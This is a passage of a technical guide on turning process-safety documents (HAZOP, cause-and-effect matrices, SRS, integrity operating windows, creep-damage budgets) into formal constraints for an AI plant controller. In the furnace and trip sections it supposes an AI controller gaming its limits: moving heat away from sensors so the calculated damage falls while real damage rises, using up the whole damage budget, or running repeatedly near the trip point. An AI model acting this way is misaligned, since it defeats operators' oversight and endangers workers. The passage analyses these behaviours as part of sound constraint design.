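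Language models have similar difficulties with STPA. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, used ChatGPT for STPA of emergency braking and electricity demand management, and concluded that it may be inadequate without human intervention. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found weaknesses in both ChatGPT and Gemini when they were used alone. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, say that a typical failure is a constraint too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". Their tool creates an empty slot for each combination of a control action and one of the four types of unsafe control action, and the model must fill the slot or explain why it doesn't apply. This prevents the model from skipping a combination, but only for the control actions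 it has listed.

A model-written draft may make human reviewers worse at finding the hazards it omits. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) describes four ways this could happen. The draft sets the categories reviewers think in, and checking its entries leaves less time to look for other hazards. Reviewers may also doubt a hazard that the model didn't mention, and managers may shorten the schedule because the draft took only minutes. At the separator, a neat list of valve and transmitter faults could keep reviewers from asking about water in the liquid.

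Siddique illustrates the effect with a calculation. Suppose that a person working alone finds 85% of the hazards and the model finds 65%. If the person reviews the model's draft, the four effects together reduce the chance of finding a hazard that the model missed from 85% to about 8.6%. The total is then:

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086 ≈ 0.68

The person and the model together would find 68%, 17 percentage points less than the person alone. If the person first completes an analysis and then asks the model for gaps, the result is 90%.

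All these inputs are assumptions, as Siddique acknowledges, and nobody has measured them in safety engineering. Some are also inconsistent. Siddique calculates 88% for people and a model working separately, but this assumes three people, while the 68% assumes one reviewer. With one person, the same formula gives about 84%, slightly less than the person finds alone, even though adding a second list of findings can't reduce the total. The 90% is also unsurprising, because in that formula the model can only add hazards. The formula leaves out the time people spend rejecting invalid suggestions, which made up most of the output in the study by Lee and colleagues.

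The numbers therefore don't show how large the effect is, but the mechanisms are plausible and the precaution takes little effort. The HAZOP team should finish its own rows before it sees any from a model. An engineer can then give the model the rows, the constraints and the list of gaps, and ask which deviations are missing. Each suggestion should go through the same procedure as the team's rows, with a named signal, a hazardous state and a calculated time. A suggestion that fails this procedure may be nonsense or another hazard without a sensor, so an engineer has to decide which it is before deleting it.

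## Formalizing cause-and-effect matrices and safety requirement specifications

According to the separator's HAZOP row, the SIS has one duty, which is to close XV-102 less than 25 seconds after T, the reading of LT-102, reaches 15%. The SRS specifies how the SIS does this. It includes the logic of every trip, as Fernández, De Assis and colleagues explain in *Towards the Optimization of the Safety Life-Cycle for Safety Instrumented Systems* (2021). Engineers often write that logic as a cause-and-effect matrix, a table whose rows are trip conditions (causes), whose columns are actions (effects) and whose cells define how each cause triggers each effect. Unlike a HAZOP row, a matrix can be translated into formulas almost mechanically, but the engineer has to know what its symbols mean.

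### The meaning of a cell

Companies use different variants of the matrix, so the same letter can have different meanings at two plants. IEC published a standard for the notation, IEC 62881, in 2018. The European particle physics laboratory CERN uses its own rules, adapted from oil and gas practice. Fernández, Blanco and colleagues define them in *Cause-and-Effect Matrix Specifications for Safety Critical Systems at CERN* (2019):

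| Cell | The effect is active when |
|---|---|
| X | The cause is active |
| N | The cause is inactive |
| A1, A2, … | All causes with the same number are active together; NA1 means that this cause must be inactive instead |
| TON20 | The cause has been active for more than 20 seconds (on-delay) |
| TOF20 | The cause is active, or was active within the last 20 seconds (off-delay) |

Several entries in one column combine with "or", and so do entries separated by a comma in one cell. The CERN paper illustrates the rules with four inputs and two outputs:

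| Cause | Q01 | Q02 |
|---|---|---|
| I01 | X | |
| I02 | TON20 | A1, A2 |
| I03 | NA1 | A1 |
| I04 | A1 | NA2 |

Each column becomes one formula:

Q01 = I01 or (I02 for more than 20 s) or (I04 and not I03)

Q02 = (I02 and I03) or (I02 and not I04)

I02 belongs to both groups in the Q02 column, so Q02 can't be active without it. In temporal logic, the on-delay is H[0,20] I02, where H is the operator "historically". An off-delay needs the operator O, "once", which is true if a statement held at some moment in the past, so TOF20 on I02 would be O[0,20] I02.

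CERN also uses "or" when the same effect appears in several matrices. This is safe for an action such as "close XV-102", because any of the matrices can then trigger it. It is dangerous for a permission such as "XV-102 may open", because the permission could be given when the conditions in only one matrix are met. Power converters at CERN run only with such a permission. In the paper's example, a single final matrix joins all the conditions for each converter with "and".

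### The separator's matrix and its time limit

The separator's matrix needs only two causes, the low level and a shutdown button in the control room:

| Cause | Close XV-102 | Sound the trip alarm |
|---|---|---|
| T is below 15% | X | X |
| Shutdown button pressed | X | X |

With K for the command that closes XV-102 and B for the pressed button, the first column becomes:

G ( K = ( T < 15 or B ) )

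B must be true when someone presses the button, but safety circuits often work the other way round. In CERN's example, the temperature and flow switches send "false" when the cooling water is too hot or flows too slowly, so a cut wire looks like a dangerous condition. If the separator's button is wired this way, its cells need N instead of X. With X, XV-102 would close as soon as the plant started, and the engineers would notice. Inside an "A" group, the same mistake can stay hidden until the other causes in the group become active.

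The matrix doesn't specify how fast the valve must close. Suppose the SRS adds that if the level is below 15%, the shutdown valve is closed within 15 seconds. With C for "XV-102 is closed":

G ( T < 15 → F[0,15] C )

The level falls three percentage points in 15 seconds, to 12%, or six points with the bypass open, to 9%. Liquid still covers the outlet in both cases, and 15 seconds is well within the 25-second limit from the HAZOP row. But if the vessel is full of water and the bypass is open, the SIS has less than 14 seconds to act, so this requirement doesn't cover that case.

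The 15 seconds could consist of one second for the transmitter, one for the logic and 13 for the valve. Engineers can check the logic's share on a computer, but they have to measure the valve's on the plant.

A small change to the matrix can make it contradict the formula. Suppose waves in the vessel make T flicker around 15%, and an engineer replaces X with TON2 to avoid needless trips. If T now dips below 15% for half a second, the formula requires the valve to close, but the matrix leaves it open. The engineer has to change the formula as well:

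G ( H[0,2] T < 15 → F[0,13] C )

The total is still 15 seconds, so the valve has to close in 11 seconds instead of 13.

### What the SRS adds to the matrix

According to Fernández, Blanco and colleagues, the specification of a SIF must contain at least its logic, its SIL and how often the plant expects to need it. Cholarisk's *Safety Requirement Specification*, a consultancy's page, gives a longer list that includes the safe state, the sources of demand, the response time, the reset and the highest acceptable rate of spurious trips (trips without a real hazard). The following table gives possible entries for the separator:

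| SRS item | Possible entry | Risk if nobody specifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | One transmitter, LT-102 | "Low level" could mean one reading or two out of three |
| Latching | XV-102 stays closed after the level recovers | The valve reopens at 15% |
| Reset | By an operator, with T at 25% or higher | The reset may override the trip |
| Sensor fault | Alarm at once, trip after eight hours without repair | Different faults have opposite effects |
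| Response time | 15 seconds | The valve may be too slow |
| Spurious trips | At most one in ten years | Needless shutdowns |

The matrix can express a vote. With three transmitters, the cells "A1, A2", "A1, A3" and "A2, A3" trigger the trip when any two transmitters read below 15%. The engineers still have to decide what happens when one transmitter is out for repair. Letting either of the other two trip the plant makes the vessel safer but causes more spurious trips than requiring both to read low.

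**Latching and reset.** CERN's basic rules produce stateless logic, in which the output depends only on the present inputs, apart from the two delays. With an X in its cell, the separator's trip therefore ends as soon as T is back at 15%. Suppose the level valve is stuck open and five litres a second flow in. The level falls to 13.5% while XV-102 closes, rises to 15% in another 15 seconds, and falls again when XV-102 reopens. The shutdown valve would cycle about twice a minute until it wore out or an operator stepped in. The earlier formula, G ( T < 15 → F[0,15] C ), permits this because "eventually" requires only one moment with the valve closed. A better formula uses the operator W ("weak until"), with R for a reset by an operator while T is at least 25%:

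G ( T < 15 → F[0,15] ( C W R ) )

C W R means that the valve stays closed until the reset, or for good if nobody resets it.

**Sensor faults.** Many transmitters send their reading as an electric current, with 4 milliamps for 0% and 20 for 100%. A cut wire gives no current, which a simple program treats as a very low level, so the plant trips. A fault that drives the current too high looks like a full vessel, so the trip never acts. To avoid these unintended responses, the engineers should make the program recognise currents outside the normal range. They should then decide, as the consultancy Kenexis says in a podcast on the SRS, whether to trip the plant or keep it running with temporary protection until someone repairs the device. At the separator, an operator could watch the other transmitter, LT-101, in the meantime. This check won't detect a transmitter stuck at 50%, because its current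 is within the normal range.

**Spurious trips.** A limit of one spurious trip in ten years can't be a formula about a single record, because it is a rate and depends on the hardware. But engineers can at least exclude trips that the logic itself causes:

G ( K → O ( T < 15 or B ) )

This means the program never commands XV-102 to close unless the level has been low or someone has pressed the button at some point. If the program also trips on a sensor fault, the formula has to include that cause. Spurious trips can also be hazardous. With XV-102 closed and five litres a second flowing in, the level rises from 50% to 90% in 400 seconds, and liquid may then enter the gas outlet.

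Pakonen, Pang and colleagues (2016) collected 1,079 formal properties from projects in the Finnish nuclear industry for *User-friendly formal specification languages*. Two thirds had the form "this is always true", with no reference to other moments, so a stateless matrix could probably express many of them. But 24.4% referred to a specific past or future state, for example to describe a delay or a sequence. Two analysts wrote all the properties, and another pair might have written a different mix, but engineers will probably still need formulas that refer to time for a substantial share of their trips.

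Ed Marszal, president of Kenexis, objects to SRSs that repeat 29 items for every SIF and argues that trip points and sensor ranges belong on the instruments' data sheets. Keeping them there would avoid contradictory copies, but a program that reads only the SRS would then lack the 15% figure. According to Kenexis, the IEC 61511 committee is also replacing the term "process safety time" with "maximum equipment response time", so engineers should check when a time limit starts before copying it into a formula.

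### From an ambiguous table to generated code at CERN

CERN applied its matrices to a test bench for superconducting magnets. The bench's safety system follows IEC 61511, although the bench isn't a process plant. The system is large enough to show where simple notations fail, with 42 analogue inputs (such as temperatures), 130 digital inputs and 56 outputs. Four power converters can feed five benches, two of them at the same time.

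The process experts had described normal operation in a table of about 250 rows and eight columns. A cell could contain a 1, the name of a power converter or a phrase such as "if PC1, 1 when all conditions fulfilled". An empty cell could mean "must be off" or "doesn't matter". The table was convenient for the experts, but a programmer had to guess parts of the logic, and no program could generate tests from it.

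The risk analysis also led to 28 SIFs, which the engineers wrote as Boolean formulas in a Word document. The formulas were unambiguous but hard to check by eye. One SIF cuts a converter's power permission when the cooling of its cables fails. In simplified form, it trips if a certain connection is in use and any of four switches detects high temperature or low flow. In a matrix, this takes four "A" groups, one per switch, each of which includes the two signals that identify the connection.

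A single matrix for the whole facility would have had hundreds of rows and dozens of columns, so the engineers split it into two levels. The lower level shows which safety sensors trigger each SIF, and the upper level shows which equipment each SIF acts on. Normal operation has its own pair of levels. The paper reports clearer communication and easier maintenance but doesn't count the errors the new notation prevented.

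In *Towards Automatic Generation of Fail-Safe PLC Code Compliant with Functional Safety Standards* (2023), Germinario, Fernández and Blanco generated the safety program for another of CERN's magnet test benches from 19 matrices with more than 350 variables. Such programs run on a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that repeatedly reads its inputs, runs its program and sets its outputs. The generated program was not yet in service when they published. An engineer had spent a great deal of time writing the existing one by hand.

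The generator has no safety certificate, so CERN checks its output. A second program produces test cases and formal properties from the same matrix, and the engineers test and verify the generated code against them. This reveals errors in the generator but not in the matrix. If someone typed 5% instead of 15% in the separator's matrix, the code would still satisfy the property, and the trip would not act until gas was breaking through.

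### Checking the program against the specification

CERN verifies its PLC programs with PLCverif, a tool it released as open source in September 2020. As Lopez-Miguel, Tournier and Fernandez (2022) describe in *PLCverif*, the tool translates the PLC program into a mathematical model. The engineer writes a requirement, either as a formula or by filling the gaps in a standard sentence. For the separator, the requirement could be "whenever T is below 15% at the end of a program cycle, K is on at the end of that cycle". A model checker then looks for a combination or sequence of inputs that violates the requirement and, if it finds one, returns it as a counterexample.

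The main obstacle is the number of combinations of input values. A single 16-bit input has 65,536 possible values, and two have more than four billion combinations. Good algorithms help considerably, but some programs are still too large for the tool. *Applying Model Checking to Highly-Configurable Safety Critical Software*, by Fernández, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2022), covers the system that keeps people away from the beam of one of CERN's accelerators. For one function with about 5 × 10⁵⁵⁵ combinations of inputs and settings, PLCverif proved a requirement for all 16 groups of safety devices in 41 seconds. In another function, it found two counterexamples, one caused by a variable missing from the written formula and the other by a bug in the program. The team fixed the bug before the system went into service.

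CERN later verified a program for another laboratory, GSI in Germany. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service*, by Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues (2025), describes the access system that keeps people out of areas with radiation at a GSI accelerator facility. Three teams worked independently: engineers at GSI wrote the requirements, one team at CERN wrote the program, and another team at CERN verified it. When the verifiers found a discrepancy, they reported it to the GSI engineers, who worked with the programmers to find its origin.

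The program used ready-made functions from Siemens whose code is secret, so the verifiers had to write their own versions. One of these functions checks that a device has followed its command within a set time. A plant could use the same function to check that XV-102 has closed. The verifiers simulated the original, recorded its outputs and adjusted their version, about 100 lines of code, until it matched. They checked the match only in the situations they simulated, and the proof for the whole program depends on that match.

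The paper's appendix sorts the discrepancies that CERN has found in several projects, including the one for GSI. The most common type was an incomplete requirement, where the program did what the engineers wanted but the written requirement didn't fully describe it. The other types were bugs in the program and small documentation errors, such as a misspelled variable. The appendix doesn't give numbers, but its examples of incomplete requirements apply easily to the separator:

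| Type of gap | Example at the separator |
|---|---|
| Priority | The level is low while an operator presses the reset |
| Incomplete diagram | Requests for manual and for AI control arrive together |
| Shared variable | One module assumes that another keeps the setpoint between 40% and 60% |
| Timer | A faulty transmitter recovers for a second during its eight-hour repair time |

The priority gap could be dangerous. If one line of the program sets the trip and a later line clears it on reset, the later line overrides the first unless another condition applies. An operator who holds down the reset button would then keep XV-102 open while the vessel drains. The timer gap could have a similar effect, because a transmitter with a loose wire may repeatedly restart the repair timer, so the plant never trips.

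Incident data also point to the specification. In *Out of control*, the UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE) analysed 34 incidents involving control systems. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* reports the primary causes:

| Primary cause | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
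| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

The 44% corresponds to 15 incidents, so the exact share means little. The data are also old, because HSE's *Out of control* (2003) kept the incident analysis from the 1995 first edition, although HSE considers its lessons still valid. The incidents also differ from CERN's most common discrepancy, in which the program worked as intended and only the document was incomplete. Such a gap may never cause an accident at an ordinary plant, but it matters much more to someone who derives an AI controller's constraints from the document, because the constraints will lack whatever the programmers knew and didn't write down.

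### Matrix rows from a knowledge graph

In *Automating Cause–Effect Specification with Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models*, Vyas, Gill and Mercangöz (2026) of Imperial College London tried to automate the writing of cause-and-effect matrices. They start from a knowledge graph, which stores a plant's equipment, operating modes, faults, symptoms and safety actions as linked items. A query collects related items and turns them into rows. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, then rewrites each row as an explanation for operators and as a formal rule that a program can check.

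In a test on a small plant that mixes and bottles liquids, the pipeline produced 15 rows that covered eight faults with six different actions. All the rules had valid syntax and used only items from the graph, and the checks found no conflicting or redundant rules.

The reported checks are useful, but a wrong row can pass all of them. Suppose the graph for the separator links "level valve stuck open" to the action "close LV-101". The rule would have valid syntax, use real tags and conflict with no other rule, but it would be useless because LV-101 is the valve that is stuck. The right action is to close XV-102.

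The links between faults and actions come from templates that people prepared for common equipment, so the pipeline reproduces their judgement, including any mistakes. The language model has little influence on these links because its instructions prohibit new thresholds, tags and equipment. This restriction is sensible, but it also means that a better model wouldn't correct a wrong action.

The coverage figures are equally limited. The rows include all eight faults in the graph, but they can't include a fault that nobody entered. The query also starts from the safety actions, so a fault without an action produces no row, even though this is the gap an engineer would most want to find. The paper treats an average of one action per fault as complete coverage, but the average would be the same if one fault had two actions and another had none.

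The rows also contain no trip points or time limits, so an engineer would still have to supply the 15% and the 15 seconds. The rows often start from a fault such as a partly open valve, which an SIS can't measure directly. The researchers could test whether the rows are right by comparing them with a matrix that experts had prepared independently, or by simulating each fault and checking that the action prevents the harm. The paper reports neither test, although the plant already has a simulation model that includes faults. For now, the pipeline seems most useful for keeping the matrix, the operators' explanations and the formal rules consistent.

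### Trip logic in the AI controller's plant model

An AI controller needs the trip logic to predict what the plant will do. Its model of the separator should therefore include the fixed rule that XV-102 closes within 15 seconds when T falls below 15% and stays closed until an operator resets it. While XV-102 is closed, moving LV-101 has no effect on the level. If the training data include such periods but not the position of XV-102, the controller may learn a wrong relation between LV-101 and the level.

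Written requirements are often incomplete, so engineers should compare this rule with the program that runs in the SIS. They should also test what happens after a reset. If LV-101 is wide open at reset, the level immediately starts to fall again, so the plant needs another constraint that forbids resetting the trip until LV-101 is closed.

The proof that the AI controller is safe must not rely on the trip. Suppose the AI moves LV-101 directly, and the engineers use a verifier to prove that the level never reaches 5%. If the plant model contains a trip that always works, the proof succeeds whatever the AI does, even if it opens LV-101 and drains the vessel to 15% every hour. The engineers should therefore remove the trip from the model when they verify the AI's own constraint, which is to keep the level at 30% or higher. A training simulator should include the trip but count every activation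 as a failure. Otherwise the controller may learn that running close to 15% carries no penalty.

A controller that repeatedly pushes the process to the trip point would also exceed the one demand a year assumed in the trip's reliability figure, and it might quickly wear out a valve chosen for rare use. Before the AI controller goes into service, engineers should add it to the SRS's list of assumed demand sources and estimate how often it will cause a trip.

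## Turning operating limits and damage limits into constraints

A single variable usually has several limits, which come from different documents. The separator's level has five on its lower side:

| Limit | Level | Usual source | What happens there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target range | 40–60% | Operating procedure | The AI controller chooses its setpoint |
| Alarm | 30% | Alarm list | An operator tries to stop the fall |
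| Trip | 15% | SRS | The SIS closes XV-102 |
| Safe operating limit | 8% | Table of safe operating limits | Safety consequences become possible |
| Physical limit | 5% | Vessel drawing | Gas breaks through |

This invented site chose 8% by adding three percentage points to the breakthrough level to allow for inaccurate readings. For a pressure, the last row would be the mechanical design limit, such as 5 bar for Goteti's vessel.

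The AI must keep the level within the target range and the alarm limit, which also keeps it clear of the other three limits. The safe operating limit of 8% is too low to be the AI's constraint, but it is useful for checking whether the trip acts early enough. The trip does so here, because the level stays at 9% or higher even with the bypass open.

### What US rules require

The US workplace safety rule for highly hazardous chemicals (eCFR, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, as of August 2026) requires employers to document "safe upper and lower limits for such items as temperatures, pressures, flows or compositions" and evaluate the consequences of deviating from them. Employers must do both before they analyze the plant's hazards, but if the original technical information no longer exists, they may reconstruct it during that analysis. A parallel Environmental Protection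 Agency rule, in the text published by J. J. Keller, lists the same four kinds of variable. Neither list mentions level, although "such items as" in the workplace rule could include it.

The workplace rule also requires operating procedures to cover the operating limits, the consequences of deviation and the steps to correct or avoid it. These steps are often more useful than the limits for writing constraints, because they connect a value to an action, such as closing LV-101 when the level falls below 30%. But the rule doesn't require employers to specify how long a variable may stay beyond its limit or which combinations of values are unsafe, so a table with one minimum and one maximum per variable can satisfy it.

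### Unsafe combinations inside the limits

Suppose the plant also has a furnace that heats oil as it flows through steel tubes. The table allows a heat input Q of 4 to 10 megawatts and an oil flow V of 20 to 50 kilograms a second. Warming a kilogram of this oil by one degree Celsius takes 2.5 kilojoules, so the oil's temperature rises by 400 × Q / V degrees. If the rise exceeds 100 degrees, the oil starts to break down and leaves solid coke in the tubes.

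| Temperature rise | Flow of 20 kg/s | Flow of 50 kg/s |
|---|---|---|
| Heat input of 4 MW | 80 °C | 32 °C |
| Heat input of 10 MW | 200 °C | 80 °C |

Each value in the table is within its own limits, but full heat with the lowest flow doubles the permitted rise. Over the whole range, more than a quarter of the combinations are unsafe. An operator knows not to fire the furnace hard at low flow, whereas an AI controller needs the constraint in writing:

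G ( Q ≤ 0.25 × V )

Engineers could instead narrow the separate ranges until every combination is safe. With a minimum flow of 20 kilograms a second, that would cap the heat input at 5 megawatts, half of what the furnace can deliver.

The constraint has to apply to the measured heat and flow as well as to their setpoints. If the AI raises both from their lowest values to their highest, the old and new setpoints are safe, but the heat may rise faster than the flow and break the constraint during the change. The AI must therefore raise the flow first when increasing both, and lower the heat first when reducing them.

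Corrosion limits can also depend on combinations of variables. In crude oil distillation, for example, more sulfur in the feed can speed up corrosion above 260 °C (American Institute of Chemical Engineers [AIChE], 2020). A single maximum for sulfur, set to protect the hot pipes, would be needlessly strict for the cooler ones.

### Integrity operating windows

The separator's level limits guard against an event that takes minutes. An integrity operating window guards against slower damage, such as corrosion or creep, the gradual stretching of hot metal under load. The main guide is the American Petroleum Institute's Recommended Practice 584, *Integrity Operating Windows* (second edition, 2021). Davis explains in *Implementing an 'Integrity Operating Window' Program* that these windows cover variables that can harm equipment if they stay outside their limits for a predetermined length of time.

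The practice has three classes of limit. In the following table, the typical times come from Inspectioneering's *Integration of Integrity Operating Windows into Process Safety Management* (2020), and the examples come from Davis and AIChE. The last column is a suggested translation for an AI controller and isn't part of the practice.

| Class | Time to damage | Example | Response | Constraint on the AI |
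|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Hours to days | Acidic water at the top of a crude oil column | Operators correct it immediately | A threshold it must not cross |
| Standard | Weeks to months | High metal temperature in a furnace tube | Operators and specialists receive an alert and plan a correction | A limit on accumulated exposure |
| Informational | Long term | Nitrogen in the feed | Specialists follow the trend | None, but the engineer records an assumption |

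Companies use different names for these classes. Davis notes that some call critical limits "safe operating limits", so an engineer may find that two documents name the same value differently or use one name for different values. *Managing an IOW Implementation Program from Development to Sustainment* (Hall, 2024) observes that many sites define the windows but never set up a full programme to manage them. An engineer should therefore check whether anyone still maintains a window before using it as a constraint.

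At present, information about the windows mostly goes to people rather than controllers. Inspectioneering's *Integrity Operating Windows* (2025) describes systems that send alerts to dashboards, emails and phones when a variable exceeds its limit. Someone then decides how urgent the problem is, but an AI controller needs the constraint to specify the urgency. Some variables are measured from laboratory samples, which AIChE says are often taken weekly. A controller that changes the process every few minutes could keep it outside such a window for most of a week before anyone noticed.

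According to AIChE, the windows also keep the plant within the operating conditions that specialists assume when they plan inspections. If an AI controller runs the furnace tubes hotter than assumed, the next inspection may come too late, even if the controller never exceeds a safe operating limit.

### Limits on accumulated time

Let M be the metal temperature of a furnace tube in degrees Celsius, with a standard limit of 610. The constraint G ( M ≤ 610 ) allows the AI to run the tube at 610 °C all year, which does much more damage than the single hour at 630 °C that it forbids. Forbidding more than 24 consecutive hours above 610 °C would be better, but the AI could satisfy that constraint by cooling the tube to 610 °C or below for one minute a day.

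To enforce a limit such as 100 hours a year, the constraint has to add up separate periods. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* that ordinary signal temporal logic can't do this. If readings come at fixed intervals, an engineer could in principle express the limit in ordinary signal temporal logic by listing every forbidden combination of hours, but there would be more than 10²⁰⁰ of them.

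Chen and colleagues therefore add an operator that measures the total time a statement is true within a time window. They apply it to a US standard for generators that feed the power grid. The voltage may never exceed twice its nominal peak. In any minute, it may exceed 1.7 times that peak for at most 1.6 milliseconds in total and 1.3 times for at most 16 milliseconds.

An engineer could write similar steps for the furnace tube, with fewer hours allowed at each higher temperature. Within a step, every hour counts the same whatever the temperature, so the AI would have a reason to run just below the temperature where the next step begins. A formula for creep damage avoids the steps.

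### Calculating creep damage

The Larson-Miller relation connects the temperature of a metal to the time it takes to rupture. With M in degrees Celsius and t in hours, it is:

P = ( M + 273 ) × ( 20 + log t )

Adding 273 converts the temperature to kelvin, and "log" is the logarithm to base ten. P depends on the stress in the metal, so it stays the same if only the temperature changes. The constant of 20 is an approximation that suits carbon-manganese and low-alloy steels, according to TWI's *What is the Larson-Miller parameter?*.

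Suppose the tube would last 100,000 hours at 600 °C. That lifetime is realistic, since *Creep Damage Analysis of Delayed Coker Unit DCU Heater Tubes* (Rao, Singh and Bhattacharya, 2024) gives it as the typical design life for tubes of one common steel. The logarithm of 100,000 is 5, so P is 873 × 25 = 21,825. At 630 °C, dividing P by 903 gives 24.17. Subtracting 20 leaves a logarithm of 4.17, so the tube would last about 14,800 hours.

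An increase of 30 °C thus shortens the tube's life by a factor of almost seven. A hundred hours at 630 °C use about 0.7% of the life, compared with 0.1% at 600 °C. The same calculation for other temperatures gives:

| Metal temperature | Time to rupture | Life used in 100 hours | Life used in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 590 °C | 195,000 h | 0.05% | 4.5% |
| 600 °C | 100,000 h | 0.10% | 8.8% |
| 610 °C | 52,100 h | 0.19% | 17% |
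| 630 °C | 14,800 h | 0.68% | 59% |
| 650 °C | 4,400 h | 2.3% | Ruptures after six months |

### Damage as an extra signal

Lindblade, Ray and colleagues, most of them engineers at ExxonMobil, describe how engineers calculate a tube's total damage under the fitness-for-service standard API 579-1. Engineers divide the tube's history into segments, calculate the share of the tube's life used in each from its temperature, pressure and wall thickness, and add up the shares. The total usually may not exceed 1.

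This total can serve as a signal, D, which starts at zero for a new tube. Each hour at temperature M increases D by one divided by the number of hours to rupture at M. A program can update D from live readings, and the ExxonMobil team's web application already calculates such a value continuously for heaters and boilers. *A framework for probabilistic prediction of remaining useful life in structural materials* (Maudonet, Matt and Cunha, 2024) describes the general form, in which a damage variable changes with the load.

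Temporal logic needs D because its basic statements compare the present value of a signal with a number. The temperature now says nothing about last year's, but D summarises the tube's whole history in one number. The limit on lifetime damage then becomes a very simple formula:

G ( D ≤ 0.8 )

The 0.8 keeps a fifth of the calculated life in reserve. But this constraint takes years to have any effect, and an AI with a short planning horizon could use up most of the allowance in the first year. If the tube should last ten years, engineers can give the AI a budget of 0.08 a year. With Y for the damage since 1 January:

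G ( Y ≤ 0.08 )

This is still not enough. At 630 °C, the AI would use up the year's budget in 49 days. From then on, even normal operation would violate the constraint, so the furnace would have to shut down in February. The constraint therefore has to reserve enough for the rest of the year. If the furnace can do its basic job at 590 °C and r is the number of hours left in the year:

G ( Y + r / 195,000 ≤ 0.08 )

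On 1 January, the reserve is 0.045, which leaves 0.035 for hotter operation, enough for about 560 hours at 630 °C. Critical limits, including the upper temperature limit, remain as thresholds separate from the budget, because very hot metal can fail quickly or in ways other than creep. Limits can also change with the operating mode.

### Errors in the damage figure

D looks as exact as a level reading, but it's the result of a calculation with several uncertain inputs.

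Samples of the same metal can break at different times under the same test conditions. *Research and Simulation Analysis of Life Prediction in Notched Structures*, a study of a heat-resistant alloy, reports lives from 243 to 283 hours in repeated tests under one condition, and notes that scatter is generally greater at low stress. Furnace tubes operate at low stress for years, so engineers have to extrapolate from shorter tests at higher stress. Maudonet and colleagues warn that the metal may fail by a different mechanism in those tests. When they simulated the uncertainty for a low-alloy steel, the distribution of predicted lives was strongly skewed, with a long tail of very long lives. The average is a poor basis for a budget because most tubes would fail before reaching it.

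The predicted life also depends on the constant. TWI mentions that engineers sometimes use 30 instead of 20 for other materials. With 30, the tube's life at 630 °C would be about 6,900 hours instead of 14,800, even though both constants give the same life at 600 °C. More elaborate models don't necessarily remove this uncertainty. *Uncertainty quantification for damage mechanics models using the bootstrap method* (2024) found a considerable spread in the life predicted by a sophisticated damage equation.

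Adding the shares under the linear damage rule assumes that an hour at 630 °C does the same damage to an old tube as to a new one, and that the order of hot and cool periods doesn't matter. The rule also leaves out fatigue, the damage from repeated changes in load. Maudonet and colleagues point out that creep and fatigue often occur together and can interact. An AI controller that changes the temperature every hour may add thousands of small cycles that never occurred under human operators. Corrosion also thins the wall, which raises the stress and shortens the remaining life at every temperature.

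Temperature sensors cover only a small part of a furnace's metal, so they can miss hot spots. If a flame heats one part of a tube to 630 °C while the nearest sensor shows 600 °C, then each year D rises by 8.8% while the hot spot loses 59% of its life. The tube would rupture in less than two years. An AI controller can make this worse if it learns to shift heat away from the sensors, because D would then fall while the actual damage increased. Regular infrared scans can find hot spots, and the engineer should calculate D for the hottest place rather than for the sensor.

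**Unknown past exposure.** Lindblade and colleagues note that engineers often have to assume temperatures where the history has gaps. Suppose the tube is eight years old and the first three years of records are missing. If it ran at 590 °C throughout, D is now 0.36. If it ran at 610 °C during the missing years, D is 0.73, and less than one year's budget remains before the limit of 0.8.

Finally, the tube itself may be defective. *Significant reduction in creep life of P91 steam pipe elbow* describes a pipe that lost much of its creep life after short service because its steel had an abnormal internal structure, which could not have been detected from temperature records.

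Assuming the worst for every input may make the constraint too strict to use. If engineers add 10 °C to each reading and halve the calculated life, a tube at 590 °C appears to lose 17.5% of its life a year, so the annual budget of 8% would rule out even normal operation. It is more practical to include known errors, such as the sensor's tolerance, in the calculation and cover the remaining uncertainty with a reserve and inspections.

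### An optimizer that spends the whole budget

A damage budget can make the plant less safe than the crude threshold it replaces. Operators who keep the tube at 590 °C use 4.5% of its life a year and leave 3.5 percentage points of the budget unused. An AI controller rewarded for throughput has a strong incentive to use the rest.

After ten years, D would be 0.45 under the operators and 0.8 under the AI, both below 1. But suppose the tube's real life is only half the calculated life. The AI's tube would then rupture after a little over six years, when D is only 0.5. The operators' tube would still be intact after ten years, at 90% of its real life, because their caution left room for an error that nobody had calculated.

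Plants already use up such margins deliberately. Lindblade and colleagues suggest that if the tubes will need replacing before the maintenance shutdown after next anyway, the plant can raise their temperature to "squeeze additional margin" from them. In E2G's *Creep Assessment of a Heater Tube Using SagePlus*, a refinery asked whether it could run its tubes hotter to use the available margin. This can be reasonable, since replacing tubes with half their life left wastes money. But engineers examine a particular tube before making this decision, whereas an AI controller would make it again every hour from a single number.

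The simplest remedy is to lower the budget. At 5% a year, slightly more than the operators used, the AI could run at 630 °C for only about 80 hours. This keeps most of the old margin but gives up most of the economic benefit.

Engineers can also put a price on damage. If new tubes cost $2 million, an hour at 630 °C does $135 of damage to them, compared with $10 at 590 °C. The AI should choose the higher temperature only when doing so earns at least $125 more an hour. This stops it from wearing out the tubes for a trivial gain, but the price of new tubes doesn't include the cost of a fire after a rupture. The AI should therefore still have to stay within the damage budget.

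Engineers can check D only by inspecting the tubes. Creep makes a tube swell, so they can measure its diameter during a shutdown and correct D if the tube has aged faster than calculated. The first inspection should come early. After three years at the full budget, D would be 0.24, and even a tube that lasts only half as long as expected would have about half its life left.

It is probably best to start with a budget close to the operators' past use, add a penalty for damage, and raise the budget only after inspections support it. A single good inspection result is weak support, because the inspectors may not have measured the hottest part of the tube. AIChE warns against dropping a window just because a shutdown revealed no damage.

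## Turning layer-of-protection frequencies into probabilistic requirements

The separator's constraints state what the AI controller, the SIS and the valves must do, but not how often a device may fail to do it. Those frequencies come from the LOPA. Suppose the company tolerates one rupture of the low-pressure vessel in 100,000 years, or 10⁻⁵ a year, which is also Goteti's target for an accident with a single death. The LOPA team starts with the frequency of the initiating event and multiplies it by the PFD of each protection layer:

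| Step | Value | Running result, per year |
|---|---|---|
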